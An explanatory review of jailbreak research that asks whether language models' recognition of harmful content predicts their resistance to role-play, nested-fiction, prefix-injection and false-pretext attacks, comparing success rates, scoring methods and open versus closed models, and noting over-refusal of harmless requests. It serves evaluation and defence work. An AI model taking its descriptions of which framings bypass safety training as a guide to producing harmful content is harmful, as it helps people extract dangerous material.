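# Does a language model's ability to recognise harmful content predict its resistance to jailbreak prompts?

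## What recognition and resistance mean, and how each is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Further training teaches them to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak prompt is one designed to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Many such prompts state the forbidden request openly but place it inside a story or a game.

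A model can recognise that a prompt is harmful and still comply with it. Suppose someone asks for a letter that will cheat a pensioner out of some savings, and wraps the request in a story about a con artist teaching an apprentice. The model labels the text harmful when asked, but writes the scene, letter included, when given the same text without the question. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, using prompts that nest harmful requests in layers of fiction. Llama labelled all of the prompts harmful but resisted only 34% of them when it had to answer. The paper also reports gaps in the same direction in five open models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

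Recognition is a model's ability to say correctly, when asked, whether a request or text is harmful. Resistance is how often a model declines to produce harmful content when given a jailbreak prompt. The recognition-resistance gap is the share of harmful prompts a model recognises minus the share it declines to answer. In that test, Llama recognised all the harmful prompts but declined to answer only 34% of them, a gap of 66 percentage points.

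### Scoring recognition

The simplest test of recognition shows the model a text and asks whether it is harmful, yes or no. The score is the percentage of harmful texts that the model labels harmful. This can mislead, because a model that labels every text harmful scores 100%. A fair test also needs harmless texts, preferably including some that sound alarming.

Refusal rates have the same weakness. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, deal with it by using signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. Let H be the share of harmful requests a model refuses, and FA (for "false alarm") the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Then:

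d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ measures how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and c measures its overall tendency not to refuse. Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 74% and 26%. Both separate the two kinds of request about equally well, with a d′ of about 1.3, but A refuses more of both kinds (its c is −0.64, against 0 for B). Counting only the harmful requests would therefore make A look safer.

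Gupta and Tanwisuth found that d′ differed widely across 13 models. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, mostly changed c. Every model refused more readily when instructed to prioritise refusal than when instructed to answer, while d′ changed less, and less consistently. (The three closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual scores are rough.) This d′ is calculated from refusals, not verdicts, so it doesn't measure recognition in the strict sense, but the results still show that a high refusal rate is not evidence that a model can tell what is harmful.

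*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Claude v1.3, a 2023 model from Anthropic, refused every harmful request that came with a role-play attack. It also refused a harmless control request under the same attacks, a behaviour called over-refusal. The refusals therefore don't show whether Claude was responding to the harm or only to the role-play.

Some researchers test judgement by multiple choice instead. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, wrote each safety question in two forms, one open-ended and one with safe and unsafe answers to choose from. They passed a model on a multiple-choice question only if it chose correctly however the options were ordered. Most of their 14 models, all long superseded, almost always gave safe open-ended answers, but many did poorly on multiple choice. Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese open model, scored 100% on the open-ended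 questions and 45% on multiple choice, while GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 100% and 96%.

So a model can also show the opposite mismatch from Llama's, behaving well but judging poorly. Wang and colleagues concluded that such models had memorised a style of safe answer without understanding what makes it safe. That is plausible, though the multiple-choice format may explain some of the mismatch. On science questions, the same models averaged 76% in multiple choice and 82% in free answers, which shows that they could handle the format. But Wang and colleagues describe the order-swapping rule only for the safety questions, and a model that tends to pick option A would fail under that rule regardless of what it understood.

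### Scoring resistance

Studies usually report resistance as an attack success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts tried that got a harmful answer, so a lower rate means more resistance. It is hard to decide what counts as a harmful answer. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found four methods in use: human review, keyword matching, chat models acting as judges, and text classifiers, which output a label or a score.

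Keyword scoring searches replies for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every reply without one as a successful jailbreak. It costs almost nothing and was the second most used method in those papers. Another method gives the request and the reply to a judging model, which classifies whether the reply provides what was requested. Human judgement remains the reference standard, but it is slow and expensive.

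An invented example shows how the counts come apart. Ten role-play prompts ask a model for the fraudulent letter, and the replies fall out like this:

| What the reply does | Replies | Successes by keywords | Successes by a careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines with "I cannot" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Warns about fraud in other words, gives no letter | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tells the con artist's story, never gives the letter | 2 | 2 | 0 |
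| Gives the letter | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the letter after a character says "Sorry I'm late" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack success rate | 10 | 60% | 30% |

Keywords put this model's resistance at 40%, the judge at 70%, and the keyword count contains errors in both directions.

Both kinds of error occur in real data. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents about poisoning. The keyword check scored this as a successful jailbreak. The opposite error appeared when Ding and colleagues ran a set of ready-made jailbreak templates on Google's Gemma-2. The keyword success rate was 52%, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the replies an average harm score of 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. Even if every reply counted as a success scored 5, the other 48% must have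 averaged at least 4.5, so the keyword check counted replies as refusals that GPT-4o rated as very harmful.

The scoring method can determine whether a model appears resistant to a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when replies were scored by keywords, but 2.7% when they were scored by a judging model. When the team read 50 of one model's replies, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The nested-fiction attack, which is more relevant to this report, succeeded against Vicuna-7B 78% of the time by keywords, 32% by the judging model and never by a trained classifier, so the model's measured resistance ranged from 22% to 100%.

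Judging models do better than keyword matching, but they also need checking. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The best judge agreed with people on 92.3% of replies in the first and 95.2% in the second, though the team that built it also built one of the datasets. The second dataset leaves out plain refusals and keeps the hard cases. In that dataset, people rejected about 35% of the replies that the judge from JailbreakBench, a common benchmark, had labelled as successes. When Davis and colleagues kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judging model, the measured success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%.

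Measured resistance also depends on how many tries the attacker gets and how confused replies are counted. Llama 2-7B refused all 50 of Nguyen and colleagues' requests when they asked each once with no jailbreak, but when they asked each 100 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. A model that can't follow a prompt hasn't resisted it in any useful sense. Wei and colleagues labelled replies by hand and used a separate "unclear" label when the model had not understood or had wandered off topic. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo that label on 91% of prompts in a text encoding that GPT-4 could read.

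### Role-play framing

Role-play framing is a jailbreak prompt that gives the model a character, story or pretended situation. Early taxonomies called it "pretending". The best-known is in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* by Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), who collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a website devoted to them. Three of the researchers labelled the prompts independently, then compared their labels and agreed on ten patterns in three types.

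Pretending changes the context of the conversation but keeps its intention, since the user still wants the forbidden answer, only from a character or as part of a mock experiment. Attention shifting changes both the context and the intention by giving the model a different task, such as continuing a text, translating or working out what a program would print, which produces the forbidden content as a by-product. In privilege escalation, the user tells the model that it is in a special mode where the rules no longer apply.

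Pretending appeared in 97.44% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 17.96% and attention shifting in 6.41%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one prompt can combine types, though 77.6% of the prompts used only pretending. These figures describe how common each type was in the prompts people were writing in spring 2023, not how often it worked. Liu and colleagues also measured success by checking replies from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 by hand, and character role-play worked 87.4% of the time. That figure includes two topics that the models did not restrict at all, and both models are now obsolete.

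Roleplay jailbreaks are still in use. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) describes a current version in which a persona, a scenario and instructions about the response surround a request that stays visible. The boundary between roleplay and other types is a little unclear, since Liu and colleagues classified story continuation as attention shifting.

Liu and colleagues also claimed, without testing it, that under pretending the model is aware that it is answering the question as part of a game, while under attention shifting it may be unaware that it is revealing anything.

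### Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

One explanation for why jailbreaks work is that the model fails to recognise the harm because the prompt presents the request as fiction or research. If so, the model should classify most of the jailbreak prompts it answers as harmless. The recognition-resistance gap should be small, and models that are better at recognising harmful content should resist more jailbreaks. The framing should also remove the difference between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. Teaching models to recognise harm inside fiction would then solve much of the problem.

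The rival explanation is that the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. Wei and colleagues suggested a mechanism for this, which they call competing objectives. A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In one type of attack, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. A refusal would be a very unlikely continuation after that opening, so the model goes on to answer the request. In their tests, this attack worked on GPT-4 for 22% of harmful requests, and for 6% when they replaced the agreement with a neutral greeting. They argue that popular role-play prompts work partly the same way, by giving the model detailed instructions for playing a character.

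If this account is correct, a model should label as harmful the same jailbreak prompts that it answers, and its recognition should be much better than its resistance. Improving recognition alone would then do little to improve resistance. The model's internal signal of harm should persist under the jailbreak's framing but have less effect on the reply, so the useful remedies would be those that make the model refuse prompts it recognises as harmful.

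Wei and colleagues offered competing objectives as a hypothesis. Their evidence was indirect because GPT-4 and Claude are closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's service. They also didn't ask the models to judge the prompts. The second failure they proposed was mismatched generalisation, in which safety training doesn't cover everything a model can do. A model may then answer an encoded request because it never learned to refuse requests in that code. It may still be able to recognise the harm, since it has to decode the request to answer it and might well call it harmful if asked.

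Asking a model whether content is harmful changes the prompt, so a model that answers "harmful" when asked may not have recognised the harm while writing a story that a jailbreak prompt requested. A wide gap between recognition and resistance therefore supports the explanation that the model recognises harm and complies anyway, but doesn't prove it. The model could also be able to recognise the harm but fail to do so unless asked.

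### Three questions that are easy to run together

One version of the question is whether, within a group of models, those that recognise harmful content better also resist jailbreaks better. An evaluator who hopes to replace jailbreak attacks with a recognition quiz that takes fewer resources needs the answer to this version. The usual statistic is a rank correlation, which compares the models' order by recognition with their order by resistance. It is +1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores how far apart the models are, and with only five models a value of 0.7 or more occurs by chance about one time in nine.

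Even a strong correlation between recognition and resistance wouldn't show that recognition causes resistance, because a company that spends more on safety training may improve both scores separately. If every model recognises nearly all harmful content, recognition scores vary too little to predict differences in resistance.

The question can also be asked about a single model: does it resist more often on the harmful prompts it recognises than on those it misses? Suppose a model recognises 80 of 100 harmful prompts, and resists 40 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20. It resists half the prompts in each group, so whether it recognises a prompt doesn't predict whether it will resist it. This could be true even if the model scored higher than every other model on both recognition and resistance.

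The question can also be about mechanism, that is, whether a model's internal signal of harm causes it to refuse. Verdicts and refusal counts can't show this, because a signal may be present and accurate without influencing the reply. Researchers have to change the model's internal states and see whether its refusals change too, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with role-play prompts.

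## Open and closed models under the same fictional framings

If recognition predicts resistance, the models that best resist role-play should also best recognise harm. Testing this requires knowing how much resistance differs between models and where the large differences are. Many people expect them to be between closed and open models.

Ding and colleagues tested three open and three closed models on 50 distinct harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, putting each request in two fictional framings. ReNeLLM rewords the request and nests it in an ordinary-looking writing task, while DeepInception nests it in layers of fiction. Every model kept its default system prompt and ran at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most likely words. The table gives attack success rates with no added defences, counting an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal keywords.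 The numbers in brackets are the average harm scores, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o assigned to the replies.

| Model | Type | Nested scenario (ReNeLLM) | Nested fiction (DeepInception) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Open | 100% (4.62) | 96% (4.76) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 100% (4.86) | 92% (4.54) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 90% (4.50) | 70% (3.68) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 100% (4.74) | 94% (4.56) |
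| GPT-4o | Closed | 98% (4.74) | 72% (3.84) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 20% (1.72) | 6% (1.24) |

Closed models look safer than open ones on average because of Claude. The open models average 97% on the first attack and 86% on the second. The closed models average 73% and 57%, which is 24 and 29 percentage points lower, but their individual results span 80 points on the first attack and 88 on the second. The two GPT models average 99% and 83%, about the same as the open models.

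The sample is small, but sampling error can't explain a difference of this size. With 50 requests, Claude's 20% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 11% to 33%, and GPT-4o's 98% with nothing much below 90%. The keyword counts are a bigger worry, but here the harm scores back them up: on nested fiction they put the six models in exactly the same order. (GPT-4o was grading its own replies along with the others, which isn't ideal.)

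All six models date from 2024, so these rates are not current. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on chatbots, also found differences among closed models. Gemini and ChatGPT-4 consistently triggered their safety mechanisms, while the results for ChatGPT-3.5 depended heavily on the type of jailbreak.

Open models differ from one another just as widely. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports tests of seven small open models, including the three above, with 50 prompts of each of five types. Plain role-play succeeded 62% of the time on Mistral-7B and 2% to 14% of the time on the other six. Success rates for hypothetical framing ranged from 18% on Llama-3-8B to 94% on Mistral-7B.

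Pooled over the seven models, role-play succeeded 14.0% of the time, hypothetical framing 53.4% and the bare request 7.7%. Hypothetical framing succeeded nearly four times as often as role-play with the same models and judge, so a model's resistance to fictional framing depends a good deal on the type of fiction.

These rates count partial answers as successes, and the judge rated only 2.6% of all replies fully harmful. The scoring method also changes the order of the models. Llama-3.1-8B was the second most resistant of the seven when scored by the judge, with an overall success rate of 18.4%, but the least resistant when scored by simple rules, with 40.8%. The correlation between resistance and recognition across these models could therefore differ between the two methods.

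### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer open and closed models also overlap in their resistance to jailbreaks. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 models of both kinds. Three of the tests measure resistance to jailbreaks. One uses manipulative instructions and role-play, one puts the request in code, and one has an attacking model that keeps rewriting its prompts. On a scale where 100 is the most resistant, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models scored 98.6 to 99.2 and Anthropic's closed Claude 4.5 scored 98.5. Google's closed Gemini 3 scored 70.4, and the older GPT-4o scored 51.4.

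OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120B did slightly better than its closed GPT-5, scoring 91.9 against 90.2. This comparison is especially informative because the same company trained both models.

A high safety score can partly reflect over-refusal. Deniz and colleagues found that models with stronger safety training refused more harmless requests, and that a model can score 99.3 on safety while refusing a third of harmless requests.

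A model's version can affect its resistance to jailbreak prompts more than whether it is open. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives results for several models on the same 96 jailbreak prompts. Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B failed on 63.5% of them when it wrote out its reasoning first, and a later release of the same size failed on 17.7%. The failure rate also fell for Google's closed models, from 30.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1% for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, though the second figure comes from a single trial. Among xAI's closed models, Grok 3 mini failed on 76.0% and Grok 4 on 5.2%.

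The two Qwen releases have the same developer, size and openness, yet resistance rose from about a third of the prompts in the earlier release to more than four fifths in the later one. If recognition drives resistance, the later release should also be much better at recognising those prompts as harmful.

The Gemini 3 results also depend heavily on the attacks used. The preview resisted 97% of FlagEval's prompts, but Gemini 3 scored only 70.4 in the tests by Deniz and colleagues, which include attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

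*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models with and without five jailbreak methods. Meta's open Llama models looked safe on direct requests, but jailbreaks multiplied their rate of harmful answers, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The closed Claude models resisted the jailbreaks, and some gave fewer harmful answers with them than without. The weakest performers included both open and closed models, with harmful-answer rates of 45.33% for the open DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and above 30% for both the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open Llama 4 Maverick.

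Tong and colleagues describe Llama's pattern as a "soft defence", which screens the surface of the input, and Claude's as a "hard defence", which stays consistent while the model writes its reply. If they are right, Llama fails mostly because it doesn't recognise harmful content in disguise. But they infer this from success rates, and a model that recognised the harm and answered anyway would produce the same rates.

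A closed model that resists a fixed set of prompts may still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. In a safety report, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and five other models, including both open and closed ones, under the same protocol. GPT-5.2 had the strongest and most balanced results, but all the models were highly vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and worst-case safety rates fell below 6%.

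Role-play also works where there is little harm to recognise. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) describes prompts that try to persuade an AI grader to give student code a better mark. Across six models, role-play succeeded between 58% and 98% of the time, averaging 88%. This high success rate fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that role-play works partly because models follow instructions. The closed models again included both strong and weak ones. GPT-4.1 mini was the easiest model to fool, while Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the attacks that didn't use a persona.

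### DeepSeek, GLM and the American comparisons

In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). On OpenAI's closed o1-preview, 26% worked.

The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar results that autumn. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models under public jailbreak prompts.

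Researchers with less of a stake than CAISI, whose announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates", get similar numbers. Ding and colleagues found that R1 failed, by keyword count, on 96% of the nested scenarios and 98% of the nested fictions they tried. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request they made directly, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

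CAISI's test compares DeepSeek's models with four US models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two groups differ in country, developer and, except for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open, type of release. These results therefore don't show how open models behave in general.

The same DeepSeek model can look nearly defenceless or the most resistant of four, depending on the attack prompts. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) used a fixed set of adversarial prompts and a score on which lower means more resistant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.032, Moonshot's open Kimi K3 0.048, GPT-4o 0.053 and the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.203. The audit was small and conducted by one person.

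Chinese open models also differ from one another. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly stated malicious purpose, and chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with or without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak tended to make its replies less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models but less often than the other Chinese models.

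By contrast, when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to develop software exploits as an agent, it never refused. The tasks had no overtly malicious framing, so a model that relies on stated intent to recognise harm would be expected to accept them. But security professionals do similar work legitimately, so Z.ai may not have trained the model to refuse it.

The difference between requests and tasks may also explain an apparent conflict between assessments by CAISI and the nonprofit SaferAI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. If SaferAI's tasks also lacked an openly malicious purpose, its cyber result agrees with CAISI's.

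### A pretext instead of a jailbreak

A user can also give a false reason for asking, without inventing a character or a story. In 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center published a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism asked 23 open and four closed models for help with terrorism. The testers asked each question once and used no jailbreaks. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when they changed the stated reason from causing harm to doing research and kept the technical content the same.

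Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The article concludes that the divide between safer and less safe models is not between open and closed ones. Four closed models are too few to say much about closed models as a group, but Falcon3's ranking shows that closed models are not always safer than open ones.

The rise from 17% to 42% may reflect sensible judgement on the information the model has. A request from a real researcher is less harmful than one from a terrorist, and the model may have no way to tell that the stated reason is false. If so, the problem is that the model can't check the reason, not that it recognises harmful content poorly or fails to act on what it recognises.

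Other replies in the pilot fit the explanation that models recognise harm and comply anyway. In 15% of replies, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content. The warning could be a stock phrase that comes with the topic, so it doesn't prove that the model had assessed the request. (The averages also include two models whose safety training somebody had deliberately removed, which makes the whole group look a little more compliant.)

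The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, judged open models more harshly. Its report *The Safety Divide* put ten prompts on antisemitic and dangerous topics to 17 open models, ten times each. Some prompts were framed as a student's question or asked for the answer in the form of a book. None of the models refused a prompt about an old antisemitic conspiracy trope, and 14% of replies to a request for Holocaust denial material contained harmful content.

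ADL combined rates of refusal, evasion and harmful content into a guardrail score out of 100. Among the open models in the main results, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 84, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, at 57. Of the two closed models tested for comparison, GPT-4o scored 94 and GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 99, but ADL left it out of most of the results because it refused nearly everything.

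In ADL's study, the scores of open and closed models overlap considerably. The scoring is crude. It searches replies for refusal phrases and for words such as "weapon", so a careful answer that explains a stereotype can lose points on both counts. ADL suggests that GPT-5 scored lower partly because OpenAI designed it to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would refuse. ADL describes the study as exploratory and doesn't report settings such as temperature or system prompts.

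### Why the comparison is confounded

Many of these tests compare an open model on its own with a closed model inside a complete service, where the developer's filters may block a prompt or reply regardless of how the model would have responded. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and several Claude Opus models with their developers' filters on, and tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers with no filters added. Deniz and colleagues also left the services' filters on.

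The choice suits both teams' aim of measuring what users actually encounter, but it is a poor test of whether recognition leads to resistance, because a refusal may come from a system separate from the model. A closed model could also have a wide gap between recognition and resistance that a good filter hides.

Kimi K3 shows how large this effect can be, because its weights are public and can be run without the filter used in its developer's service. Agarwal found that the filtered service refused 70% of harmless requests and 98% of unsafe ones. When another company hosted the same weights without the filter, the rates were 4% and 86.5%. Most of the harmless requests sent to the filtered service got empty replies, which suggests that the filter had stopped them. The model also reasoned before answering in only one of the two set-ups, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

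Testers sometimes turn off filters for closed models too. TechInformed reported that British and American government testers disabled system-level safeguards on the US closed models when they assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability in 2026. That test measured what the models can do, so its results can't be used to compare how well they resist jailbreaks.

Developers also train their models differently, whether or not they release the weights. Deniz and colleagues describe models that share an architecture but scored 56.9 and 2.6 on robustness. The difference came from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The low score occurred when developers skipped a later step that corrects the smaller model on its own outputs. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which its developer tuned for long reasoning, was more vulnerable on several measures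 than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2.

Size is another difference. The open models in Ding and colleagues' main comparison have 7 to 9 billion parameters, while developers of closed models often keep the parameter counts secret. But size doesn't seem to explain much by itself. R1 is far larger than Gemma-2-9B, yet both failed on at least 96% of the prompts in each fictional framing. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, the smallest of the seven models, Llama-3.2-3B, tied for the best resistance to role-play but had the second-worst resistance to hypothetical framing.

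Closed services also change, sometimes without notice. A developer can replace a model or adjust its filters while keeping the same product name, so a published success rate describes the service on the day of the test. A downloaded model stays as it is, so researchers can repeat an old test on it exactly, but its developer can't repair the copies people already have.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

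A fair comparison would give every model the same requests in the same framings, along with harmless requests in those framings to catch over-refusal. Each model would get the same number of attempts, and the system prompt, temperature and reasoning settings would match as far as the services allow. One judge, checked against human readers, would score all the replies. CAISI's method of choosing the best jailbreak for each model helps estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve, but different models may then face different prompts.

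Filters need to be tested separately. For an open model, researchers can compare the developer's service with the same weights run on their own servers, as Agarwal did, and keep the reasoning setting the same. For a closed model, they need the developer's help to switch the filters off. This is possible in principle, since CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Claude and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards disabled.

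Holding the developer and model size fixed is harder. The closest available comparison is between one company's open and closed models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5 or Google's Gemma and Gemini, ideally released at about the same time and similar in ability. Testers should also record the exact version of each model, as Ding and colleagues did for GPT-4o.

To find out whether the remaining differences are related to recognition, researchers would have to give every model each prompt twice, once to answer and once to judge whether it is harmful. A closed service's filter can interfere with both tests, because the judging question also contains the jailbreak prompt.

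## Benchmarks that test the same models on judging and on answering

Some researchers began testing the same models on both judging and answering in 2023. That year, Microsoft tested how well its Orca 2 models classified content and, separately, tried to get them to produce harmful content. Two benchmarks, Fake Alignment and SG-Bench, use the same harmful requests for both tasks. The models tested on these benchmarks all date from before 2025, so the scores are out of date. The pattern is still informative because many of these models refused harmful requests well but judged them badly, the opposite of Llama-3.1-8B.

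### The same questions in two formats

Wang and colleagues wrote the questions for Fake Alignment by hand, on five topics: fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue. Judging by the scores, each topic had 15 questions, for a total of 75. Most questions came with a scenario or a disguise meant to draw out an unsafe answer. For the multiple-choice version, the team added a safe answer from GPT-3.5-Turbo and a harmful one from a jailbroken model. GPT-4 judged the open-ended answers and agreed with human readers on about 92% of a sample.

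On average, the 14 models gave safe open-ended answers 95% of the time and passed 51% of the multiple-choice questions. Every model did worse on multiple choice, but the size of the gap varied widely. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Type | Safe open-ended answers | Multiple-choice questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Closed | 100% | 96% |
| Claude | Closed | 99% | 85% |
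| Qwen-14B | Open | 99% | 69% |
| Vicuna-33B | Open | 85% | 57% |
| Baichuan2-13B | Open | 100% | 45% |
| Vicuna-7B | Open | 89% | 25% |
| Baichuan2-7B | Open | 97% | 20% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Open | 85% | 17% |
| MOSS-SFT | Open | 95% | 11% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude look safe both when they answer freely and when they have to choose. The models in the bottom half of the table look safe only when they answer freely, and no model shows the reverse.

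Wang and colleagues combined the two results in two scores. Let S_O be 1 if a model's open-ended answer to a question is safe and 0 if it isn't. Let S_M be 1 if the model passes the multiple-choice version and 0 if it fails. The function I equals 1 when the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Over n questions, the Consistency Score (CS) and the Consistent Safety Score (CSS) are:

CS = (1/n) Σ I(S_O = S_M)

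CSS = (1/n) Σ ½(S_O + S_M) × I(S_O = S_M)

CS is the share of questions on which the model's results in the two formats agree. CSS is the share on which both results are safe.

Suppose a model answers nine of ten questions safely and passes five of them in multiple-choice form. If it also answered those five safely, the results match on six questions (five safe in both formats and one unsafe in both), so CS is 60% and CSS is 50%. If one of the five is the question it answered unsafely, the results match on only four, and both scores are 40%. The averages are the same in both cases, so CS and CSS add information about individual questions.

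CS can mislead by itself, because a model that failed every question in both formats would score 100%. CSS avoids this but hides the direction of a mismatch. A model that refused everything and recognised nothing would score zero, and so would one that recognised everything and refused nothing. The separate percentages are more useful for comparing recognition with resistance. (For Baichuan2-13B, whose open-ended answers were all safe, both scores simply equal its multiple-choice result of 45%.)

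The team also tested whether training models to answer safely would improve their judgement. They trained ChatGLM2-6B and MOSS-SFT on the safe answers to the open-ended questions, and both models then answered all of those questions safely. But their scores stayed low on the multiple-choice questions, where they had to pick the safe answer from a pair. ChatGLM2-6B rose from 17% to 29%, and MOSS-SFT fell from 11% to 7%.

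The two abilities still tended to go together across all 14 models. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.5, though the open-ended scores are so close that a few questions could change the order. *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) reports a much closer relationship. Models' scores on its 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety correlated at 0.99 with safe behaviour in a constrained writing test and at 0.91 in an open-ended one. But the benchmark contains no jailbreak prompts, and some of its questions are about physical and mental health, so a high score partly reflects general knowledge.

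### Adding jailbreak prompts

Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, tested judging, plain requests and jailbreak prompts together. They gave 13 models the same 1,442 harmful requests in four ways:

- The model answers the request as it stands.
- The model answers the request inside each of six types of jailbreak prompt. Two of the six are role-plays that give it an amoral character, and the rest include instructions not to refuse and unrelated tasks that distract from the request.
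- The model chooses the better of two replies, one harmful and one a refusal.
- The model labels single replies as safe or unsafe, with equal numbers of each.

In both judging tasks, the models judge replies rather than requests, so the tasks test recognition of harmful text in general. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored the models' own replies. The table gives the percentage of failures on each test, with the models ordered by resistance to jailbreak prompts. A model that guessed would fail 50% of the time on either judging test.

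| Model | Type | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts | Choosing a reply | Labelling replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Closed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3-8B | Open | 2.1 | 7.4 | 66.1 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2-13B | Open | 0.4 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2-7B | Open | 0.3 | 11.8 | 56.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 0.0 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 0.0 | 23.6 | 20.5 | 10.6 |
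| Qwen2-7B | Open | 2.0 | 25.1 | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen-7B | Open | 0.4 | 26.9 | 52.7 | 39.1 |
| InternLM2-7B | Open | 0.7 | 26.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | Open | 1.4 | 35.5 | 9.4 | 50.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Open | 0.4 | 39.4 | 46.6 | 36.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Open | 0.1 | 39.6 | 8.2 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Open | 2.7 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 40.4 |

All 13 models resisted at least 97% of the plain requests but did worse on both judging tests. Llama 3-8B failed on 2% of plain requests but got 66% of the choices wrong, which is worse than guessing. A model can therefore refuse plain requests reliably and still do poorly on tests of recognising harm.

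The three Llama models also resisted jailbreak prompts better than any other open model, despite being poor at choosing the safe reply. Across the ten open models, the rank correlation between jailbreak failures and wrong choices is about −0.64. Models that resisted better tended to choose worse, so the choosing test would have been a misleading substitute for jailbreak attacks on these models. The Llama models account for most of this correlation, which is −0.29 without them. It is −0.15 when the three closed models are added to all ten open ones. The labelling test gives weakly positive correlations, 0.10 for the open models and 0.38 for all 13.

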